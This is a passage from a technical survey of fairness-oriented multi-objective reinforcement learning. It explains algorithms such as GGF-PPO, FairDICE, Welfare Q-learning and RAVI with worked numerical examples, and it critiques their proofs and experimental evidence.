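Linear scalarisation also weights the gradients, but its weights never change. In the van example from the previous section, the van starts in Ida's district, stays there at each step with probability q, and otherwise moves to Jon's district for good. At q = 0.5, the values are 0.91 for Ida and 8.18 for Jon, so Ida's Nash weight is about 9 times Jon's and the gradient raises q. At q = 0.95, the values are 6.55 and 3.10, so Jon's weight is about twice Ida's and the gradient lowers q. Training settles at q = 10/11, the Nash solution. Under the plain sum, the gradient keeps raising q until the van never leaves Ida's district.

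If a designer freezes the weights at those for the Nash solution, all these policies tie, as in the previous section. The gradient is then zero for every q, so the van keeps its initial policy. It reaches the Nash solution only if the weights keep changing with the values.

The agent has to estimate the values, and errors in the estimates cause errors in the weights. If Ida's true value is 2 and the estimate is 1 or 3 with equal probability, her Nash weight averages 0.67 instead of 0.5. Gini weights depend only on the order of the values, so the same error does not affect them unless it changes that order. But they jump when two people change places. At values of 4.9 and 5.1, one training step can swap the weights 2/3 and 1/3, and under maximin it can move all the weight from one person to the other. Even with exact estimates, training may stop at a policy that small changes cannot improve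 but a larger change could, because the objective is not concave in θ.

### Three algorithms for Gini welfare

Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard deep-learning algorithms to Gini welfare, which they call the generalized Gini function, or GGF. Two of them, GGF-A2C and GGF-PPO, follow the gradient above. Both train a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state, with one output per beneficiary. The critic's predictions help estimate the *advantage* Aᵢ(s, a), which is how much more return beneficiary i can expect if the agent takes action a in state s instead of following its usual policy there. Both algorithms make an action more likely when the weighted sum w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

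To set the weights, the algorithm stores the starting states of past runs, averages the critic's predictions over them and gives the largest weight to the beneficiary with the lowest average. The same weights then apply in every state. If the algorithm re-ranked the beneficiaries by predicted value at each state, it would ignore any lead a beneficiary had already gained, as the replanning agent did in the bandit of Cousins and colleagues. A2C (advantage actor-critic) uses the weighted advantages directly, while PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also limits how much one update can change the probability of an action.

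The third algorithm, GGF-DQN, adapts the deep Q-network, which learns a value Q(s, a) for each action and has no separate policy network. In GGF-DQN each Q(s, a) is a vector with one entry per beneficiary. After the agent takes action a, receives the reward vector r and lands in state s′, the network moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γQ(s′, a*),

where a* is the next action for which this target has the highest Gini score.

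GGF-DQN picks a* separately for each possible next state, maximising welfare within that state alone. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one state the agent can end the run with (10, 0) or (4, 4), and in the other with (0, 10) or (4, 4). With weights of 2/3 on the smaller return and 1/3 on the larger, the unequal results score 3.33 and the equal one scores 4, so GGF-DQN chooses (4, 4) in both states. Choosing the unequal result in both would give expected returns of (5, 5) and a score of 5. Siddique and colleagues acknowledge that GGF-DQN optimises an average of Gini scores, which by Jensen's inequality is only a lower bound on the Gini score of the average returns. They would have preferred to average over next states before choosing a*, but found this hard to compute.

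GGF-DQN also learns a deterministic policy, which can be a serious handicap. In the two-armed bandit where one arm pays Ida and the other pays Jon, a learning target that includes a reward for Ida has a higher Gini score if the next action pays Jon. The learned values are therefore those of an agent that alternates, (5.26, 4.74) if it starts with Ida and (4.74, 5.26) if it starts with Jon. Both have a Gini score of 4.91, and an agent that sees only the current state has no record of whose turn it is. If it always breaks the tie the same way, one person gets everything and the actual score is 3.33. GGF-A2C and GGF-PPO can learn to choose each arm with probability one half.

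### Maximin as a contest over weights

Training on maximin by following the gradient means helping whoever is currently worst off, then switching when someone else falls behind. There is a smoother way, which starts from the fact that the smallest value is also the lowest weighted average of the values that any choice of weights can produce. With w ranging over non-negative weights that add up to 1,

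max over policies of min over w of Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ = min over w of max over policies of Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ.

The two sides are equal because the attainable value vectors form a convex set when policies may randomise. The right side describes the contest between Mandal and Gan's two learners, in which the agent maximises a weighted sum and an opponent changes the weights to minimise the agent's best score.

In the van example, if Ida's weight is w, the highest possible weighted sum is the larger of 10w and 9(1 − w). This is lowest at w = 9/19, where it equals 4.74, the maximin welfare. But at that weight, always staying with Ida, always leaving her at once and every policy in between give the same weighted sum. So even when the opponent has found the right weights, an agent that maximises the weighted sum may choose a policy that gives one person nothing.

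Park and co-authors (2024) developed a max-min method for agents that learn by interacting with an unknown environment. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *FairDICE* that the method uses entropy regularisation, which gives the agent a small bonus for choosing its actions unpredictably. In the two-armed bandit with equal weights, the bonus breaks the tie between policies by making an even split the only best one. It also makes the policy respond gradually to the weights. If the bonus is 0.1 times the entropy of the action probabilities, raising Ida's weight from 0.50 to 0.51 raises her share from 50% to 55%, whereas without the bonus it would jump to 100%.

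The bonus lowers welfare where randomising is unnecessary. When a third arm gives both people a reward of 2/3, the best maximin policy always pulls it, and each person's value is 6.67. With the same bonus, the agent pulls it only 73% of the time and the values fall to 6.21. A smaller bonus reduces this loss but brings back the abrupt jumps.

### Learning from records of past decisions

When trying out actions is too risky or expensive, as it can be in medicine, the agent has to learn from a fixed set of records that an earlier policy produced. The records contain little about actions that this policy rarely took, so the agent can badly overestimate their value and cannot correct the error without new trials.

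FairDICE, the method of Kim and colleagues, deals with this by maximising

Σᵢ u(Vᵢ) − β D,

where u is a concave function such as the logarithm, D measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from that of the records, and β sets the strength of this penalty. The recorded rewards cannot simply go through u one by one, because averaging the results would give a different objective. Kim and colleagues therefore introduce a free number kᵢ for each beneficiary, maximise Σᵢ u(kᵢ) and require kᵢ to equal Vᵢ. A multiplier μᵢ enforces each requirement, and at the optimum

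μᵢ = u′(Vᵢ).

With the logarithm, this weight is 1/Vᵢ, as in the policy gradient for Nash welfare. The method finds the weights and the policy together, and needs only one extra number per beneficiary. For each recorded state and action, it also calculates the ratio of how often the new policy should visit it to how often the old policy did. In large problems, a network then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with each action weighted by its ratio.

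Kim and colleagues prove that if D is strictly convex, freezing the weights at their final values and maximising the weighted sum minus the same penalty gives the same unique policy. The penalty breaks the ties that made frozen weights useless for the van. A search over fixed weights could therefore find the fair policy, but it would be slow, because eight beneficiaries with weights in steps of 0.1 give 19,448 combinations, each needing its own training run.

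The penalty is meant to keep the agent away from actions it knows too little about, but if the earlier policy was unfair, it also preserves some of that unfairness. Suppose there is one state, and the records come from an operator who served Ida 90% of the time and Jon 10%. Maximising Nash welfare alone would give an even split. With a standard quadratic penalty, the best policy serves Ida 55% of the time at β = 0.1, 71% at β = 1 and 85% at β = 10. A designer with many records of both actions can keep β small, but one with few records of serving Jon has to choose between relying on unreliable estimates and continuing to neglect him.

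### Several agents learning together

In some problems each beneficiary is also an agent that acts, such as one robot in a team. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train such agents to maximise a shared objective, the alpha-fair welfare of their values. They divide agent j's advantage by

(ν + Vⱼ)^α

and add up the results, where ν is a small positive constant that keeps the denominator above zero. With values of 2 and 8 and a negligible ν, the worse-off agent gets 4 times the weight at α = 1 and 8 times at α = 1.5. With ν = 1 and α = 1, the ratio is only 3, so the constant again weakens the priority for the worse-off.

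Xu and colleagues apply the welfare function to the values from each starting state and then average over starting states, whereas Siddique and colleagues average the values first. Suppose the values for two agents are (8, 2) from one starting state and (2, 8) from another, equally likely one. The averages are (5, 5), so GGF-PPO has no inequality to reduce. The method of Xu and colleagues favours the agent with the lower value from each starting state, which requires every agent to remember where the run began.

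If all the agents change their policies at once, changes that would each help alone can cancel out or do harm. Xu and colleagues therefore let the agents update one after another in random order, each taking into account the changes already made by the others. Each agent also pays a penalty for moving far from its old policy, because the estimated advantages are reliable only near that policy. They prove that under this procedure the shared objective never falls, and that any joint policy the process converges to is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can raise the objective by changing its own policy alone. (This idea of Nash's is separate from Nash welfare.)

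A Nash equilibrium can still be far from the best joint policy. Suppose two agents get 5 each if both push a heavy box, 1 each if neither pushes, and 0 each if only one pushes. When neither pushes, an agent that starts pushing alone drops from 1 to 0, so training can stop at (1, 1).

The guarantee also requires very small updates. For two agents with α = 1, γ = 0.9 and advantages of at most 1, the published formula multiplies the penalty by 1,520 when ν = 1 and by 87,200 when ν = 0.1. Xu and colleagues test two algorithms, α-fair HATRPO and α-fair HAPPO. Both replace the penalty with a simpler limit on the size of each update, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

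Training often became unstable when α was above 1. The weights of agents with above-average returns then nearly vanish, so the team's training depends on the agents that are learning worst. If one of them fails to explore, the team's updates become erratic. Xu and colleagues found that smaller updates help only partly. Their theory also requires positive rewards and agents that can see the full state, which they say is rarely possible in real situations.

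### When everyone is alike

Fairness need not reduce total reward if the beneficiaries are interchangeable. Tu and colleagues study systems in which many participants, such as taxis or machines, each have their own state and compete for a limited resource, such as passengers or repair crews. These systems are *weakly coupled* Markov decision processes because the participants affect one another only through the shared limits and, in Tu and colleagues' version, through a central platform that may set prices.

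Suppose all participants have the same possible states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, and that their starting positions are equally likely to be in any order. Take any policy and shuffle the participants' labels at random before the run. Each of them then expects the average value V̄, and the total is the same as before. If the welfare function is anonymous and concave,

W(V̄, …, V̄) ≥ W(V₁, …, Vₙ),

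so the shuffled policy is at least as good. A policy with the highest average value that treats all participants alike is therefore optimal for maximin, Gini welfare and the power means. An engineer can train it with ordinary methods on the average reward. The equality is in expected returns, however, and one taxi may still have a bad day.

Since participants' labels don't matter, the agent needs only the number of participants in each state. For sixty machines with three possible conditions each, this reduces about 4 × 10²⁸ combinations of labelled states to 1,891 sets of counts. The network of Tu and colleagues determines how many participants should take each action, and a random draw then selects which ones. In one test, Tu and colleagues replaced the draw with a rule that always picked the taxis with the lowest numbers. The average income hardly changed, but the Gini score was clearly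 lower, so code that simply selects participants from the top of a list can undo the policy's fairness.

The theorem doesn't apply to people with different needs or abilities. Tu and colleagues suggest dividing a mixed population into types, but they don't say how to balance welfare between the types. The choice between maximin and Nash welfare would matter again in that balancing.

### What fairness cost in the experiments

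Kim and colleagues report the clearest figures on how much total reward an agent loses by optimizing a welfare function. Their agent moves through a grid of four rooms with three goals, each with its own reward component. They trained it on 300 runs of a policy that moved at random. They report the total return, the sum of the logarithms of the three returns, and Jain's index, which is 1 when all three returns are equal and 1/3 when the whole return comes from one goal. If all three measures describe the same returns, readers can use them to calculate roughly how much return came from each goal.

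| Policy | Total | Jain's index | Implied returns of the three goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy behind the records | 0.024 | 0.710 | 0.012, 0.012, 0.0008 |
| Trained on the sum | 0.086 | 0.500 | 0.068, 0.018, 0.00002 |
| Trained on Nash welfare | 0.082 | 0.996 | each between 0.025 and 0.030 |

Training on the sum more than tripled the total compared with random movement, but gave the worst-served goal less than random movement did. Compared with training on the sum, training on Nash welfare lowered the total by about 5% and raised the worst-served goal's share from almost nothing to nearly a third. The loss in the total was small because the three goals on the grid are at similar enough distances for the agent to serve them all.

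Siddique and colleagues compared their algorithms with the standard versions in three simulations, using 50 random seeds for two of them and 20 for the third. Each person's Gini weight was half that of the next worse-off person. Totals, minimums and coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) appear only in plots, which show the direction of the effects but not their exact size.

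The smallest simulation covers ten years of managing sea otters and the abalone they eat. At each step the agent can do nothing, introduce otters, police abalone poaching, control the otters, or split its effort between the last two. The standard algorithms reached a higher total density of the two species, while all three Gini versions had a higher minimum density and a lower coefficient of variation. The conclusions were the same with a weight ratio of 10 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. But the algorithms differed in more than their objectives. Siddique and colleagues tuned each one separately, and GGF-PPO's learning rate was one twentieth of PPO's.

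In the second simulation, the agent controls the lights at a junction of four roads with two lanes each. The Gini versions of the algorithms produced more even waits than the standard versions but longer average waits, a loss that Siddique and colleagues describe as limited. All the trained controllers had shorter average waits than a fixed cycle whose timing the researchers had optimised, and the fair controllers also had more even waits than that cycle.

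GGF-DQN did well with the two species but worse than the other Gini versions at the junction. Siddique and colleagues suggest this is because the controller at the junction observes only part of the situation, which makes randomised policies more useful. GGF-PPO had the best Gini score. It did about equally well with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, which suggests discounting made little difference to the long-run average. When the traffic changed over the day, GGF-PPO still had a much higher Gini score than PPO, but also a longer average wait.

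The third simulation allocates bandwidth to 16 hosts in a data centre. The weights halve at each rank, so the worst-off host has half of the total weight and the best-off host has about 1/65,000, which makes the objective close to maximin. The Gini versions of A2C and PPO gave the hosts less bandwidth on average but spread it more evenly. A fixed rule that gave every host the maximum bandwidth had the lowest Gini welfare score of the policies compared. This rule treats all hosts identically under the published reward formula, so its low score must come from congestion rather than inequality.

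In experiments by Xu and colleagues, fairness seems to raise the total. In the game Harvest, agents pick apples that grow back only if enough are left, and in CleanUp, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river instead of picking. In Harvest, the fair algorithms collected slightly more apples than the versions trained on the sum, and shared them more equally. In CleanUp, they collected only minimally more apples, and an older fair algorithm, FMAPPO, seemed to do better. These results also come as plots, whose shaded bands show fluctuations during training, not differences between independent runs.

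No policy can have a higher expected total reward than one that maximises that total, so if a fair algorithm collects more apples, the algorithm trained on the sum must have failed to maximise it. The fair algorithm may do better because giving weight to agents with low rewards keeps them learning, and the group needs them to clean the river. A difference in total between two trained policies therefore reflects both how well each was trained and how much fairness reduces the total, even when the fair algorithm does worse.

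In small problems, Tu and colleagues could separate the loss due to fairness from the loss due to imperfect learning, because they could calculate the best policy exactly. With five identical machines that wear out, the highest possible Gini score was 13.77 under one set of repair costs. Their network reached 12.96, and a version trained jointly on problems with different numbers of machines reached 13.28. Fairness doesn't reduce total reward when the machines are identical, so the whole shortfall of 4% to 6% comes from imperfect learning. A rule that replaces each machine in turn scored only 11.87. It divides repairs equally, but many go to machines that don't need one yet.

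Their larger test simulates between 60 and 300 taxis in 15 zones of New York, with demand estimated from the city's trip records. The objective adds the platform's income to the Gini welfare of the drivers. With 60 taxis, their network scored 421, against 354 for a method that optimised each dispatch without looking ahead and 260 for a rule that offered passengers to the lowest-earning drivers first. Tu and colleagues conclude that giving poor drivers priority can't make up for uncoordinated pricing and positioning. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of priority, because that rule also charged a fixed price multiplier of 5.1, while the network's average was 3.0, and fewer than half as many passengers accepted the higher price.

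### Stipulated rewards and real people

All these experiments ran in simulators, and none used a trained policy to control a real junction, network or taxi fleet. They can show that an algorithm increases the welfare computed from its rewards, but whether people are treated more fairly depends on what those rewards leave out.

Some problems lie in how the rewards are defined, so more training runs cannot resolve them. At the simulated junction, each component is the total waiting time of all the cars on one road. If one road carries twice as many cars as another and their totals are equal, its drivers wait half as long on average. In the data centre, a host's reward is its allocated bandwidth, reduced by a congestion factor that is the same for every host. A host with nothing to send therefore gets the same reward as a busy one with the same allocation. For the otters and abalone, the researchers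 chose two functions to convert the number of otters and the density of abalone into comparable scores, and different functions could reverse which species counts as worse off.

People may also respond to a policy in ways the simulator does not include. If a junction gives a side road more green time, more drivers may use it until its queue is as long as before. Taxi drivers who earn little may change their hours or leave, and the remaining fleet will then look more equal. Trip records can set the number of passengers in a simulation, but if they were collected under old prices and dispatch rules, they don't show how drivers would react to new ones. To find out, an operator would have to run the fair and standard policies in comparable places or weeks and compare the results for the worst-off people. The comparison should use a measure other than the agent's training reward, such as individual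 drivers' waiting times or take-home pay.

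## Learning to make each run fair

The algorithms in the last two sections maximise the welfare of expected returns. A designer who wants each run to be fair has to maximise expected welfare instead, so her agent must take into account the reward accrued so far. This makes the problem much harder. Unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient algorithm can get close to the best policy in every case. Existing methods either have no guarantee or are practical for only a few beneficiaries.

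### Dividing items one at a time

Fan and colleagues prove the problem hard by showing that it includes an older one as a special case. In the older problem, m indivisible items are divided among n people, and person i gets utility uᵢⱼ from item j. The goal is to assign every item so as to maximize the Nash welfare of the people's total utilities. Euiwoong Lee proved in 2017 that this is *APX-hard*, meaning that for some constant μ above 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor μ of the best welfare unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

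The proof turns the items into a decision process.

1. Each item is a state. The agent starts at the first item and moves on to the next one whatever it does, until the items run out.
2. In every state the agent has n actions, one for each person.
3. Taking action i at item j gives person i a reward of uᵢⱼ and everyone else nothing.
4. Without discounting, the return vector at the end of a run lists what each person's items are worth to her.

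Every run therefore allocates the items, and its Nash welfare equals that of the allocation. An efficient algorithm that always found a policy within a factor μ of the best would also solve the allocation problem within a factor μ, which Lee's result rules out. Randomising doesn't help, because the expected welfare of a randomised policy is an average over allocations, at least one of which is as good as the average.

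This process involves no chance and has only about as many states as items. It is difficult because the choices can be combined in so many ways, about 95 trillion for 20 items and five people. Simple rules can miss the best combination. Suppose Ida and Jon both value five items at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, in that order. Giving each item to whoever has less so far leads to totals of 7 and 5, with a product of 35. The best plan gives Ida the first two items and Jon the rest, for totals of 6 and 6 and a product of 36, so the agent has to let Ida get far ahead before it starts to serve Jon.

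The same problem is easy when the agent maximises the welfare of expected returns. Giving Ida an item with probability 0.4 then counts as giving her 0.4 of it, so the agent can in effect divide every item. The convex programme described earlier finds the best division.

### Welfare Q-learning

Fan and colleagues nevertheless propose a learning algorithm, Welfare Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), which estimate the return that follows from taking action a in state s, and corrects one entry after every step. In Welfare Q-learning each entry is a vector with one estimate per person. A run starts with accrued reward c = 0 and time t = 0, and the agent repeats these steps:

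1. In state s, it takes the action with the highest W(c + γᵗQ(s, a)), which is the welfare of what people already have plus what they can expect. With a small probability it takes a random action instead, to explore.
2. It observes the reward vector r and the next state s′.
3. It finds the action a* in s′ with the highest W(γQ(s′, a*)).
4. It moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γQ(s′, a*).
5. It adds γᵗr to c and moves on to time t + 1.

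Suppose γ is 0.9, two steps have passed and the accrued rewards c are (4, 1). The estimates are (5, 1) for going north and (1, 4) for going south. North has the higher product if only future rewards count, 5 against 4. With the accrued rewards included, the totals are (8.05, 1.81) for north and (4.81, 4.24) for south, so south has the higher product, 20.4 against 14.6. Say the agent goes south, receives (0, 1) and reaches a state with estimates of (2, 2) and (5, 0.5). Step 3 picks (2, 2), so the target is (1.8, 2.8). With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for south moves from (1, 4) to (1.08, 3.88).

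The agent counts past rewards when it acts (step 1) but not when it predicts its own later choices (step 3), so it can choose the wrong action even when every estimate is exact. Suppose Ida already has 4 and Jon has nothing, and there is no discounting. One action ends the run with a further (1, 3). The other leads to a state where the agent can choose between (2, 2) and (0, 4). In step 3, the agent ignores Ida's 4 and predicts that it would choose (2, 2) there, so the second action seems to lead to (6, 2), with a product of 12. The first leads to (5, 3), with a product of 15, so the agent takes it. But if it had taken the second action, it would then have counted Ida's 4 and chosen (0, 4), for a final (4, 4) and a product of 16.

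Chance causes a different error because the table stores expected rewards, and the agent applies the welfare function to these averages. Fan and colleagues use a coin flip to argue for expected welfare. If the environment tosses the coin, the learned estimates are (0.5, 0.5) for the flip and (0.49, 0.49) for the sure option, so Welfare Q-learning picks the flip, and Nash welfare is 0 in every run. The algorithm can respond to bad luck afterwards, but it doesn't avoid gambles that leave no time to respond.

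Discounting also makes the agent less responsive in long runs. At γ = 0.9, step 1 multiplies the estimates by less than 0.00003 after a hundred steps, so c hardly changes. Under Nash welfare, the agent then maximises a weighted sum of future rewards. The weights, 1/cᵢ, hardly change either, so someone the agent neglects from then on gains almost no extra weight.

### A gap in the convergence proof

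Fan and colleagues claim that the estimates converge to a single table, whatever the welfare function, but that this table need not lead to an optimal policy. Their proof considers an operation that replaces every entry Q(s, a) with its expected target, r + γQ(s′, a*) averaged over next states. They claim in their key lemma that the operation is a *contraction*, meaning that if the corresponding entries of two tables differ by at most D in every component, they differ by at most γD after the operation. Repeating the operation would then shrink all differences to zero.

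The lemma is false as stated. Suppose two actions in s′ have estimates of (2.01, 1) and (1, 2) in one table, and (2, 1) and (1, 2.01) in another. Corresponding numbers differ by at most 0.01, but the action with the highest Nash welfare is the first in one table and the second in the other. At γ = 0.9, the new entries for an action that leads to s′ therefore differ by 0.909 in each component, while the lemma allows only 0.009. The proof in the full version assumes that the action with the highest welfare also has the highest value in each component, which is true with a single reward but usually not with several.

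The claim about a single final table also fails. In the two-armed bandit of Cousins and colleagues, if some table stayed the same under the operation at γ = 0.9, with Ida's arm as a*, its entries would have to be (10, 0) for her arm and (9, 1) for Jon's. Jon's arm would then have the higher Nash welfare, so Ida's couldn't be a*. The same reasoning rules out Jon's arm, so no table stays the same. Repeating the operation soon makes the table alternate between two versions, and the estimates of an agent with a constant learning rate never settle. The theorem assumes a learning rate that shrinks towards zero, which might average out the swings, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

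### The taxi and the treasure

An algorithm without a guarantee can still work well, and Fan and colleagues tested theirs in two simulated grid worlds, averaging over 50 runs. They compared it with three alternatives:

- the fixed weights that gave the highest Nash welfare in a grid search;
- a mixture that follows the best policy for one person for a fixed number of steps, then the best policy for the next;
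- a stationary policy that uses the table from Welfare Q-learning but ignores accrued reward.

In the first world, a taxi carries one passenger at a time and adds 30 to a beneficiary's reward component for each passenger it delivers on that beneficiary's route. Welfare Q-learning reached the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest average reward, behind the fixed weights, which had the lowest Nash welfare. The stationary policy did worse than Welfare Q-learning on both measures, which suggests that memory was useful. A taxi with memory can repeat a short trip many times before switching to another, instead of driving the long loop through all the routes.

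The mixture came close to Welfare Q-learning in the taxi world, where serving one route at a time is a good plan. But its designers have to choose how often to switch, and they needed a separate search to find the best interval, 227 steps. In the second world, an agent collects gold, gems and swords that appear at random on a five-by-five grid. The mixture's average reward there was close to that of Welfare Q-learning, but its Nash welfare was clearly lower, because an agent looking for gold walks past nearby gems.

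The Nash agent collected about the same mix after the reward for swords was raised, as scale invariance predicts, whereas the same change had upset the balance of the agent with fixed weights. Learning took longer as the number of beneficiaries grew.

These tests provide little evidence about fairness in a single short run. Each episode lasted 10,000 steps, which gives an agent time to even out the returns. Over such long runs, expected welfare and the welfare of expected returns are often nearly equal.

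### Rounding the tallies

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an algorithm with a guarantee. The algorithm requires a model of the environment and calculates backwards from the end of the run, using the Bellman equation for the enlarged state. In this equation, the best attainable expected welfare depends on the environment's state, the accrued reward and the time left.

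Their example is a taxi that starts in neighbourhood A with three steps left. At each step it can serve its current neighbourhood, which earns 1 there, or drive to the other one. The undominated totals for A and B are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and no weighted sum selects (1, 1). Suppose welfare is the product of the two totals. With one step left in B and (1, 0) accrued, the taxi can serve B and finish with (1, 1), which has welfare 1. With two steps left in A and (1, 0) accrued, it should therefore drive to B, because serving A again leaves no time to serve B and gives welfare 0. The best plan from the start is to serve A, drive to B and serve B, so the taxi takes different actions in A at different steps.

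In larger problems there are too many possible tallies to list. The algorithm, reward-aware value iteration (RAVI), therefore rounds each person's accrued reward down to a multiple of some α after every step. Each rounding loses less than α per person. For d people and T steps the total loss is below dTα. Suppose that welfare changes by less than ε whenever people's totals change by less than δ altogether. Setting α = δ/(dT) then keeps the policy within ε of the best. Peng and colleagues put the running time at the order of

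|S|² |A| (dT²/δ)ᵈ,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. (The algorithm also loops over the T time steps, which this bound seems to leave out.)

The running time is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions but exponential in the number of people. This is consistent with the hardness proof, where the number of people can grow with the problem. For the sum of ln(1 + Rᵢ), Peng and colleagues use δ = ε/d. With T = 100 and ε = 0.1, each person's tally then needs 400,000 levels if there are two people, which gives 160 billion combinations. With five people, each tally needs 2.5 million levels, which gives about 10³² combinations.

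The geometric mean needs even finer rounding because it is very sensitive near zero. If one person has 100, raising the other from 0 to δ raises welfare by 10√δ. To keep this increase below 0.1, δ must be below 0.0001, compared with 0.05 for the smoothed logarithm. The guarantee also requires the state and action to determine the reward exactly, because expected welfare can't be calculated from average rewards alone.

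A second algorithm learns the environment by exploring, much as E4 does, and calls RAVI to compute policies. Its stopping rule requires the welfare of the best policy, which a designer would rarely know in advance.

In their experiments, Peng and colleagues set α to 1, which is far coarser than the theory requires, and ran RAVI for 100 undiscounted steps on a taxi task in a 15-by-15 grid. The table gives the average Nash welfare over ten random initialisations. The policies in the learned mixture come from Q-learning, and those in the planned mixture come from planning with a model of the environment.

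| People | RAVI | Welfare Q-learning | Learned mixture | Planned mixture | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 5.34 | 5.14 | 6.41 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 2.80 | 3.25 | 3.46 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 0.58 | 1.12 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RAVI has an advantage over Welfare Q-learning because it is given a model of the environment instead of having to learn about it, but the planned mixture is given one too and still does worse. The mixtures fail with five people because each person gets a fixed block of only 20 steps.

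Other results are harder to explain. Under maximin with two people, RAVI scored 3.00 and the planned mixture 4.07. Yet under the power mean with p = −10, RAVI scored 5.279, which is exactly what returns of 5 and 6 would give. So RAVI found a policy with a higher minimum when optimizing the power mean than when optimizing the minimum itself. With three people, it scored 5.00 on Nash welfare but only 3.31 on the power mean with p = 0.001, although the two functions are almost identical. If each delivery earns a whole unit, as the returns of 5 and 6 suggest, rounding with α = 1 loses nothing and can't be the cause. The fault is presumably in the implementation or the reporting, and it makes the exact size of RAVI's advantage uncertain.

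The test environments were also deterministic, so a deterministic policy's expected welfare equals the welfare of its expected returns. The experiments therefore test how well RAVI combines choices over time, not how it handles risk. For the same reason, maximising a sum of logarithms, as the agent did, also maximises the geometric mean reported in the table. In a random environment, these would be different objectives.

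### Combining the two criteria

Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, treat both orders of averaging as cases of one objective,

G( E( F(R) ) ),

where R is a run's return vector. F applies to each run and G applies to the averages. If F is the welfare function and G changes nothing, the objective is expected welfare. If F changes nothing and G is the welfare function, it is the welfare of expected returns.

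To deal with F, the method gives the agent a reward at each step equal to the change in F,

F(c + r) − F(c).

Over a run, these changes add up to the final value of F, apart from a constant. Suppose F is the geometric mean, and Ida has 4 units so far while Jon has 1. One more unit for Ida raises F by 0.24, and one more for Jon raises it by 0.83. The agent learns at once that helping Jon is worth more, whereas with a reward only at the end it would have to work out which step mattered. The signal isn't always this informative, because the geometric mean stays at 0 until everyone has something.

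With these rewards, maximising expected welfare becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem on the enlarged state, and standard methods for learning from records apply. The designer only has to add the accrued reward to each entry in the old runs. When G is also nonlinear, AETDICE uses FairDICE's approach from the previous section, with a penalty for moving away from the records.

A simulated taxi that serves two groups shows the difference between the criteria. Over 100 episodes, the policy for expected welfare served both groups in every episode. The policy for the welfare of expected returns served only one group per episode, chosen at random. In one comparison, the first group had received three rides by step 25. The expected-welfare policy then switched to the second group, while the other policy kept serving the first.

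Kim and colleagues also define a family of objectives that runs from expected welfare (α = 0) to welfare of expected returns (α = 1). As α rises, episodes that serve a single group gradually appear. The family uses the alpha-fair functions, with exponent 1 − α inside the expectation and α outside it. At α = 0.5, the published formula ranks guaranteed returns of (10, 150) above guaranteed returns of (40, 40), although the objectives at both ends rank (40, 40) higher. The parameter therefore changes how much priority the worse-off get as well as when the averaging happens. A plain average of the two criteria would avoid this.

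The evidence on how well AETDICE optimises is mixed. In one test a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for moving in either of two directions, and F favoured specialising in one of them. The version of AETDICE trained on this objective scored 1,067. A policy trained on a weighted sum with all the weight on the second direction scored 1,221, and a simpler method that used the step-by-step changes in F scored 1,251.

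### Several agents and one shared total

*Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to teams. In its example, several vehicles deliver a limited stock of goods to different types of household, and each type should get the same share in every run. The vehicles act separately, so one may not know what the others have delivered.

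Their method, Dec-EUPG, trains each vehicle by policy gradient and treats the others as part of the environment. After a run, vehicle i changes its parameters for the action a that it took at time t in proportion to

γᵗ W(G) ∇ log π(a | h, c),

where G is the run's whole return vector, h is what the vehicle has observed and c is the accrued reward. Actions become more likely if they belong to runs with high welfare. Because the formula applies W to the result of an actual run and the averaging happens over many updates, it aims at expected welfare itself. Welfare Q-learning, by contrast, applies W to averages.

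In the first version, c covers everything the fleet has delivered, which a vehicle often can't observe. In the second, each vehicle tracks only its own deliveries. Chouaki and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the second version was more efficient and equally fair, and that their method was as fair as a single controller directing every vehicle. A vehicle that tracks only its own deliveries can spread them evenly, but it can't make up for a household type that another vehicle failed to reach.

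### Adjusting a finished policy

All these methods train a policy for a chosen welfare function from the start. QFair, the 2026 method of Siddique and colleagues, takes a policy π that someone has already trained on the plain sum and adjusts its choices while it runs. A second network, the critic, estimates how much each action will add to welfare, given the state and the accrued reward. The adjusted policy is

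π′(a | s, c) ∝ π(a | s) exp( Q(s, c, a)/β ),

where Q is the critic's estimate and a smaller β gives it more influence. Siddique and colleagues prove that this is the best single improvement on π by the critic's estimates, under a limit on how far the new policy may depart from π. An operator can therefore respond to a new fairness rule without retraining the original network, although the critic needs its own training on runs of the old policy with some random actions mixed in.

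As mentioned earlier, Siddique and colleagues reject expected welfare and declare the welfare of expected returns as their target. But the critic's reward at each step is the change in welfare, W(c + r) − W(c), and their own theorem says that the expected sum of these changes is

E( W(G) ) − W(0).

This is expected welfare minus a constant. They then state that maximising it is equivalent to maximising their declared target, and the version in *Reinforcement Learning Journal* contains the same statement. The equivalence doesn't hold for a nonlinear welfare function when returns vary from run to run. In the coin-flip example with Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the flip scores higher under the declared target (0.5 to 0.49), but the sure option scores higher under the critic's objective (0.49 to 0.33).

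The theory therefore supports QFair as a method for the criterion that its authors reject. That may suit a designer who wants each run to be fair. A designer who wants to maximise the welfare of expected returns gets only an indirect assurance, because raising expected welfare raises a lower bound on that quantity, while the quantity itself may stay the same or fall. The published tests don't show how much the difference matters in practice, because they average the return vectors over the evaluation runs before applying the welfare function, and so never measure the quantity that the critic maximises. When γ is below 1, the training procedure also discounts the changes in welfare a second time, so they no longer add up to the welfare of the run.

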